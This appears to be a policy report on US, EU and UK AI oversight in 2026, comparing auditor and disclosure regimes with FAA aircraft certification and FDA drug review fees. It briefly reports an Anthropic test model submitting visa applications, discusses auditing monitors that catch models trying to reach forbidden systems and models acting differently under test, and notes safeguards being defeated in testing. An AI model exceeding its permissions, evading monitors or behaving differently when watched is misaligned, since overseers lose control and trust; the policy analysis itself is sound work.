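President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 nevertheless gave CAISI no role, as Axios' *AI+ Government* reported, and a Commerce Department spokesperson declined to explain why. According to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), the order asks companies to let the government test their most powerful models up to 30 days before release. It also tells federal agencies to develop benchmarks for hacking ability and set up a clearinghouse for information on software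 vulnerabilities. An earlier version allowed testing up to 90 days before release, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

Thirty days is enough to run existing tests but leaves little time to investigate a surprising result. Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* points out that the order explicitly creates no licensing or approval requirement, so a model can't formally fail. Early access still helps defence, since agencies can repair their own systems before a better hacking tool goes on sale. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) concluded that the policy centred on cybersecurity and national security, with little attention to broader safety. Agencies that are good at cybersecurity won't necessarily recognise a model slipping out of its developer's control.

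A task force, the Super Intelligence Force, now leads the federal work. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that its first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group adopted a charter on 15 October that gives it until mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. The group commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's science advisers and discussed no new laws or rules. One of its leaders, the defence official Emil Michael, is to build a system that would warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. If companies use it, the system would cover the kind of incident the state definitions miss.

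### What an auditor can test before a standard exists

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a White House accord on safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump has called it "morally binding". The task force and the companies did not agree on any dates for it until 3 December.

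| Deadline | What each company has committed to |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety; announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls; aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. That is a sensible place to start after the summer's break-ins. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of the dated commitments includes publishing their findings.

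A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with accounting rules that the company didn't write. An AI auditor hired in December 2026 has no such rules, and the standards due in January are the companies' own. The auditor can still do useful work:

- check from the logs whether a control existed and was switched on;
- compare what the company did with its published framework, which SB 53 already obliges it to follow;
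- repeat some of the company's own tests and see whether the results hold;
- plant violations and count how many the company's monitoring catches.

Suppose an auditor stages 200 attempts by a model to reach a forbidden system, and the company's monitoring catches 190 of them. At that 95% catch rate, if the company's models made 400 real attempts a year, about 20 would get through. The auditor can report the catch rate but has no standard for judging whether it is acceptable. Another company's monitoring might score 99% because its auditor staged easier attempts. Even if monitoring caught all 200 staged attempts, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, or six of the 400 real attempts. A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

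Hiring the auditors before the standards exist could help show what a standard needs to cover, through the auditors' early findings. But it also tempts companies to let the auditor draft the standard and then check compliance with it. New York City's law on automated hiring tools bars a similar conflict by requiring that the bias auditor did not help build the tool.

Finding good auditors will be difficult too. California's lawmakers thought in 2025 that the auditing industry needed until 2030 to develop, but the accord allowed three months. The company also chooses and pays its auditor, an arrangement that made pollution auditors in Gujarat less honest. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering turning the accord into binding rules. Rules that let the government choose the auditors, or at least see their reports, would fix more problems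 than rules that only made the current commitments compulsory.

### Whether disclosure can replace a strong regulator

Supporters of SB 53 have a serious argument for asking the state to do little more than make sure that developers disclose information. Journalists, academics and rival companies know more about AI than a state office could, and they will read the documents for free. Investors will avoid companies that look reckless, and courts can punish companies that lie. Disclosure rules also go out of date more slowly than technical tests written into law.

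The argument is strongest for voluntary promises. Most leading developers had safety frameworks before any law required them, and could have weakened them quietly. New York's act gives a developer 30 days to publish any material change to its framework, along with a justification. Reporters can quickly compare the two versions, so a company that drops a safeguard has to defend the decision in public.

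Some of the best-known evidence for disclosure comes from restaurants. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring them to display hygiene grades. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that inspection scores rose and hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by about 20%. Daniel Ho and colleagues re-examined the data in 2019 and attributed the fall in illness to a salmonella outbreak that had pushed up the earlier figures. Even if the grades did reduce illness, they relied on public inspectors who scored every kitchen against the same list. AI companies' frameworks are much harder to compare, because each company picks its own tests and thresholds.

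The press also can't see incident reports, the information it would want most. CalMatters (2025) reports that California's are exempt from public records requests. They go to the legislature and the governor, and may be redacted even for them. New York exempts its reports too. Secrecy is reasonable for details that would help an attacker. But with perhaps ten developers, almost any informative description of an incident would identify the company, so the anonymised annual summaries will probably be vague.

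Investors are a weaker check on catastrophic risk than on accounting fraud, where they are the victims. Most of the people a catastrophe would harm own no shares in the company, while shareholders gain if it releases a model before its rivals do. The fines are far smaller than the EU's and won't change that incentive. A $1 million fine is 0.005% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $20 billion a year.

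Courts can do more, but the risk of being sued gives developers a reason to promise less. New York's act rules out private lawsuits over violations, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains that the attorney general brings the cases under SB 53. Someone injured by a model could still sue under ordinary law and use the developer's failure to follow its framework as evidence. A careful lawyer would therefore advise a developer to write that it tests for biological risk "as appropriate", rather than promise to run a named test on every model before release, because nobody could prove that it broke the vaguer promise. New York requires frameworks to describe the company's approach "in detail", so its attorney general could challenge the worst examples, but would need expert help to argue how much detail is enough.

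Employees are probably the cheapest source of better information, since they know whether the company ran the tests it promised. SB 53 protects them from retaliation for reporting violations and lets them use the Justice Department's existing hotline. But the Senate's analysts noted that the bill didn't clearly assign responsibility for enforcing these protections. The protections also exclude contractors, which matters because the industry relies on outside testers. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees in New York will have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

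## Two older regimes: aircraft certification and drug review fees

From January 2027, New York will charge frontier developers for their own supervision, while the EU will let most providers of high-risk AI check their own products. American regulators have used versions of both arrangements for decades. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers' employees do much of its certification work. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged drug companies fees since 1992 and used the money to hire reviewers. The UK's AI Security Institute is a third model, with public funding and plenty of expertise but no regulatory powers.

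| Body | Who examines the product | Who pays the examiners | Can it keep a product off the market? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FAA | Mostly the manufacturer's employees, under FAA supervision | The manufacturer; public money pays the supervisors | Yes |
| FDA | FDA reviewers | Drug companies, through fees, and taxpayers | Yes |
| AI Security Institute | Its own researchers | Taxpayers | No |

### How the FAA delegates certification

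An airliner needs a type certificate for its design, a production certificate for the factory and an airworthiness certificate for each finished plane. Federal aviation agencies have relied on private individuals for some of this work since the 1920s, according to *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021). The present system, Organization Designation Authorization, dates from 2005 and lets the FAA delegate work to a whole company. The company sets up a unit of employees who decide whether a design or a plane meets the rules. The company pays them, but they legally represent the FAA while they do this work. The FAA can reverse their decisions or withdraw the authority at any time.

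Delegation saves the government a lot of money. In 2021 the FAA's certification service had about 1,350 staff and a budget of about $260 million, or $193,000 per person. Boeing's unit alone had about 1,500 people. Replacing them with civil servants at the same average budget per person would have cost another $290 million a year, more than doubling the service's budget. The FAA also argues that leaving routine approvals to delegates frees its own engineers to work on new and safety-critical technology.

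The EU's internal control for AI is looser than this. Under the AI Act, a provider's employees who check a hiring tool represent only their employer. No authority approves them or reserves the most dangerous parts of the assessment for itself.

### How the FAA missed the 737 MAX software

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how the plane handled. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. On one flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, faulty data from a single sensor on the plane triggered MCAS repeatedly. Both planes crashed, killing everyone on board.

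The fullest account of the certification is the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. The FAA initially delegated about 40% of the project's certification plans to Boeing's unit but kept responsibility for the safety documents on MCAS. It later delegated those too.

Boeing designed MCAS for high-speed turns that airline pilots rarely make. During test flights it found that the plane also handled unacceptably near a stall, so it extended MCAS to low speeds, where the software could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. Boeing did not update the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to include this change. It also scattered its description of MCAS across several documents, many of them revised from those for the previous 737. FAA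 engineers could not have learned from these documents how much the software could do.

Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*, reports that FAA test pilots knew about the change in the summer of 2016, and that Boeing mentioned it in briefings but played down its importance. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA relied on manufacturers to identify which changes to an older model were significant. Boeing did not identify MCAS as significant, so the FAA did not focus on it.

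The pilots' operating manual did not describe MCAS, and the FAA board that decides how much training pilots need did not fully understand the software. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a federal charge that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

The FAA began asking detailed questions only after the first crash. Its staff concluded in a draft report that an independent reviewer could not have understood MCAS from the safety assessment. Managers were still reviewing the draft when the second plane crashed.

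### Too few overseers, or too little information

The FAA office that supervised Boeing had 45 staff (the inspector general later counted 47), including 24 engineers, to oversee the company's 1,500 delegates. Over 44 working weeks, the engineers had about three and a half days a year for each delegate. They also had to approve the work the FAA had not delegated, across five aircraft programmes, and some were new to the job.

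The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that direct FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. Engineers who had worked on the software would have had reason to ask what it did at low speed and what happened if the sensor failed. Because Boeing concealed information, more engineers reading the same incomplete documents might have missed the same facts. The review also suggested that FAA engineers may have lacked the technical insight to judge compliance because they had been so little involved. A regulator that delegates work because its expertise is limited can therefore lose the expertise it needs to supervise the delegates.

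Boeing's delegates had the knowledge but were not always free to use it. The review found signs of undue pressure on them. Boeing's procedures also required delegates to try to solve problems inside the company before going to the FAA's experts. The DOT Office of Inspector General concluded in 2021 that the unit's structure did not make its members independent enough. Gates cites documented cases in which managers pressed for approvals "without sufficient time to perform a review".

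A Senate committee's whistleblower report, which AirInsight summarises, went further and found that the FAA sometimes lacked the ability to certify complex systems at all. The international review was more measured, noting that most aviation authorities delegate and that extensive delegation does not in itself make flying less safe if the authority stays engaged. The safety record supports this, since US airlines had lost one passenger in an accident in more than ten years.

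### What changed after 2020

Congress had contributed to the problem. A 2018 law told the FAA to speed up certification, partly by making full use of delegation. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 repealed that instruction and tightened the system in several ways:

- The FAA may not delegate work on safety-critical features such as flight controls until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react, according to a summary by the Office of Senator Maria Cantwell.
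- It approves the employees who act for it and can remove them.
- It assigns safety advisers to the delegates at certain manufacturers and audits each manufacturer's unit at least every seven years, as House Transportation Committee Democrats (2020) explain.
- Interfering with a delegate's work is unlawful.

Seven years between audits is longer than the MAX took to certify. But the law seems to have changed how the FAA handles new designs. When it certified the MAX-7, a smaller version of the plane, in August 2026, the FAA (2026) reported that it had itself done or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors. That review took almost a decade, although some of the delay came from redesigning the engine's anti-ice system.

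The law set up an FAA expert panel, which held more than 250 interviews and made 53 recommendations. The panel reported that Boeing's delegates still doubted whether the company's reporting systems would protect them from retaliation.

The next failure was in the factory. On 5 January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX at about 14,800 feet. Four bolts that should have secured it were missing. The plane landed safely and eight people had minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board's *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282* blames Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its workers. Boeing's process for recording removed parts had failed repeatedly, and the FAA's audits and surveillance had not ensured that the company fixed it. An October 2024 audit by the DOT Office of Inspector General, *FAA’s Oversight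 Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues*, also judged the FAA's oversight ineffective.

In this case, FAA inspectors had seen individual lapses but had no good way to connect them, and the investigators recommended that the agency keep its inspection records for longer than five years. More inspectors would have recorded more lapses but might not have noticed the pattern.

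### How Boeing got its authority back

The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates, the final approval of each finished plane, for the 737 MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022, but it never took away the company's whole delegation. In 2025 it renewed the wider authorisation for three years. That September, the FAA (2025) let Boeing issue some certificates again, with the company and the agency taking alternate weeks.

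After eight months, the FAA and Boeing had made similar findings, so the FAA returned airworthiness certification to Boeing for all 737 MAX and 787 planes from 20 July (FAA, 2026). The FAA has also raised its cap on 737 MAX production from 38 planes a month to 47 (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*).

Alternating weeks is a good way to test self-certification because the same factory supplies both sets of planes. But Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing the results and had a strong reason to be strict, so the comparison can't show how strict Boeing will be in 2028. AI regulators could still use the same method. A market surveillance authority could assess a random sample of the hiring tools that providers had already checked themselves, and compare the conclusions.

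The FAA says its inspectors will now spend more time on the production line, where they can catch defects earlier, but it may not have enough staff. In the 2025 financial year it hired 60 safety engineers and lost 91, and hired 338 inspectors and lost 424, according to AVweb's *FAA Calls For More Safety Inspectors, Engineers*. It planned to hire 90 engineers in 2026, about as many as it lost in 2025. The FAA's *2026 AVS Workforce Plan* (2026) nevertheless describes an expanded workforce, with more engineers to supervise delegates. The agency could increase supervision despite the losses if it moved engineers from other work. In December 2025 GAO, Congress's auditor, was still waiting to hear how the certification service would find gaps in its engineers' skills, five years after recommending that the FAA do so.

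### Where the aviation comparison fails

Aircraft regulators have settled methods that AI regulators lack. Boeing classed a wrong activation of MCAS as "hazardous", so it had to show that its probability was below one in ten million per flight hour. No rule sets a comparable figure for a hiring tool or a frontier model.

Even this standard left room for argument. Boeing multiplied the chance of a malfunction by a one-in-a-thousand chance that the plane would be in particular flight conditions, so the malfunction could be a thousand times more likely and still meet the standard. The international reviewers objected that Boeing had used guidance meant for choosing test flights. An AI regulator would face such disputes without an agreed target.

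Aviation also has few products and changes slowly. In 2021, the FAA had authorised only 13 companies to certify their own designs, and the first 737 MAX took almost five years from application to approval. AI companies release new frontier models every few months, and thousands of firms may build high-risk systems. Few of those firms could set up an independent unit of any size.

A bigger difference is that plane crashes are impossible to hide, and independent investigators then spend a year or more finding the cause. The FAA's faults came to light because two planes had crashed. When a hiring tool rejects qualified people, no obvious event prompts an investigation, so a bad delegation could last much longer.

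The Boeing 737 MAX is a better guide for AI than the FAA's long record of safe delegation, which comes mostly from more familiar technology. MCAS, the new software in this old aircraft design, is closer to AI than most aviation technology is. The rules didn't fit it well, its effects depended on how pilots reacted, and Boeing understood it far better than the FAA did.

### How drug companies came to pay for reviewers

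In the 1980s new drugs often waited two or three years for the FDA's decision, and patients and companies complained. Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act in 1992. The act works through a bargain that Congress has to renew every five years, and the latest renewal runs until September 2027.

1. A company pays a fee when it applies for approval and an annual fee for its approved drugs. In the 2025 financial year, an application with clinical data cost $4.3 million.
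2. The FDA spends the money on drug review, mostly on staff.
3. In return, the FDA commits to deadlines that it has negotiated with the industry. Since 1997 it has aimed to decide on 90% of standard applications within ten months and 90% of urgent ones within six.
4. The FDA may collect the fees only if Congress keeps its own funding for drug review above a set floor.

The fourth rule addresses a common worry that a legislature will use fees on companies as an excuse to cut the regulator's ordinary budget. New York's charge on AI developers has no such budget floor, but it has less need for one because the charge is meant to cover the whole cost.

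The fees greatly expanded the FDA's capacity to review drugs. Its drug review staff grew from about 1,300 in 1993 to about 2,300 in 2001. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the average review took 33 months in 1991 and 19 months in 2001. Reviews might have sped up somewhat anyway, because AIDS activists had already pushed the FDA to move faster. But in 2003 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that review times fell as staff numbers grew, whether the money came from fees or from Congress. This suggests that taxes could have paid for the same speed, but before 1992 Congress had not funded it.

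### Whether deadlines made drugs less safe

In 2008 Carpenter, Jerry Avorn and Evan James Zucker studied how the deadlines had affected safety, using approval times for all new types of drug from 1950 to 2004. Approvals had begun to bunch just before the deadlines, and the researchers compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with those approved at other times.

The drugs approved just before a deadline had more problems later, which the Harvard News Office (2008) summarises as safety withdrawals, labelling changes and manufacturing revisions. The odds of a safety withdrawal were about five times as high, but companies had withdrawn so few drugs that the true difference could have been small. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) describes the research as the first effective study of how the fee law affected drug safety.

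The FDA disputed the result. The trade publication Pink Sheet reported at the time, in *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?*, that the agency was preparing a rebuttal. FDA staff later argued in the same medical journal that the agency's own data did not show the effect. A larger 2012 analysis by Carpenter and colleagues again linked approvals just before a deadline to later safety problems.

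Difficult applications take longer, which may explain some of the problems with drugs approved near their deadlines. It can't be the whole explanation, because drugs approved after their deadlines would then have done even worse, and they did not. The FDA can also meet a deadline by refusing a drug or requesting more data. More likely, reviewers with two weeks left and a few remaining doubts find it easier to approve a drug than to write a refusal that the company will contest.

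The overall effect on safety was probably modest. Congress's auditor found in 2002 that safety problems had led companies to withdraw about 3.1% of new drugs approved in the eight years before the fees and about 3.5% of those approved in the eight years after. Patients also gained from getting good drugs more than a year earlier, a benefit the study of deadlines did not measure.

Carpenter and his co-authors would have kept the fees while "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines", a recommendation quoted in Psychiatric Times. A legislature that charges AI companies for supervision could follow this advice by setting a minimum number of specialists instead of a maximum time for each review.

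### Dependence on industry money

Critics warned from the start that fees would make the FDA too dependent on drug companies. Fees now pay for about two-thirds of the agency's work on human drugs. Every five years, the FDA negotiates with the industry over what it will do in return. If Congress failed to renew the law authorizing the fees, the agency would have to lay off many of its reviewers. This dependence gives companies influence over the agency's priorities, even if no company can buy a particular decision.

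The FDA's fee system is still better than that of the EU's notified bodies. A drug company seeking US approval can't take its application to a more lenient agency, and it pays the same fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug. An individual reviewer gains nothing by approving it. The pressure is to work quickly, and the evidence of harm that researchers have found concerns the review deadlines.

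Drug companies accepted the fees because faster approval was worth much more to them. A drug with sales of $500 million a year brings in about $42 million a month, so approval 14 months sooner adds more than $580 million in sales, against a fee of a few million. AI developers in New York don't need approval to release a model, so a well-staffed office would bring them more questions and no extra sales. They therefore have no reason to press for faster reviews or to defend the office's budget. If a state did require approval before release, developers would have reason to do both.

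Drug review also differs from AI review in what the reviewers examine. A company tests a drug in randomised trials, often with a design the FDA has agreed in advance, and patients later take the same molecule that was tested. AI has no equivalent of the randomised trial for most risks, and a developer can change a model the week after a regulator has looked at it. Ten months is a short review for a drug, but a frontier model may be out of date by then. With more money, regulators could hire AI specialists, but those specialists would still have to invent many of the tests.

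### The UK's institute without powers

Much of that invention happens at the AI Security Institute, a research organisation within a British government department, set up in November 2023. It has £66 million a year (about €76 million), while the EU's AI Office began with €46.5 million. It employs more than 100 technical staff, compared with about 40 people in the AI Office's safety unit. It also has priority access to public computing resources worth more than £1.5 billion.

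The AI Security Institute can hire people whom the AI Office would struggle to attract. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, previously led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led OpenAI's governance team. The government designed the institute to work like a start-up and lets it pay technical staff more than ordinary civil servants, with advertised packages of up to about £145,000 for senior posts. The institute was still recruiting in August 2026, and described itself in a job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, as the largest and best-funded team of its kind in the world.

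The institute tests leading models before and after release and publishes its testing software, Inspect. Its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 drew on tests of more than 30 models. The researchers got past the safeguards of every system they tried, but doing so was getting harder. Between two models released six months apart, the time an expert needed to defeat the protections against biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours. A regulator could use measurements like this to judge whether a company's safeguards were improving, which the company's own report might not show.

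But the institute can't require anything. Companies give it access voluntarily, and a company that dislikes the results can release its model anyway or offer less access next time. So the institute has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it tests, much as the FDA has a reason to meet its deadlines. The institute also runs a research fund, the Alignment Project, that takes industry money. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* announces £5.6 million from OpenAI, about a fifth of a fund that has grown to more than £27 million. This is a smaller worry than the FDA's fees because the money goes to outside researchers and not to the people who test OpenAI's models, but a government that wants independent testers should maintain that separation.

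The AI Office already has the powers that the institute lacks, including the power to appoint independent experts to evaluate models, so it could buy some of the expertise it can't recruit. That would work best for frontier models, where a few good teams can cover a few companies. The British approach is less useful for software used in hiring or tools used in hospitals, because no central institute could test thousands of products in the places where people use them.
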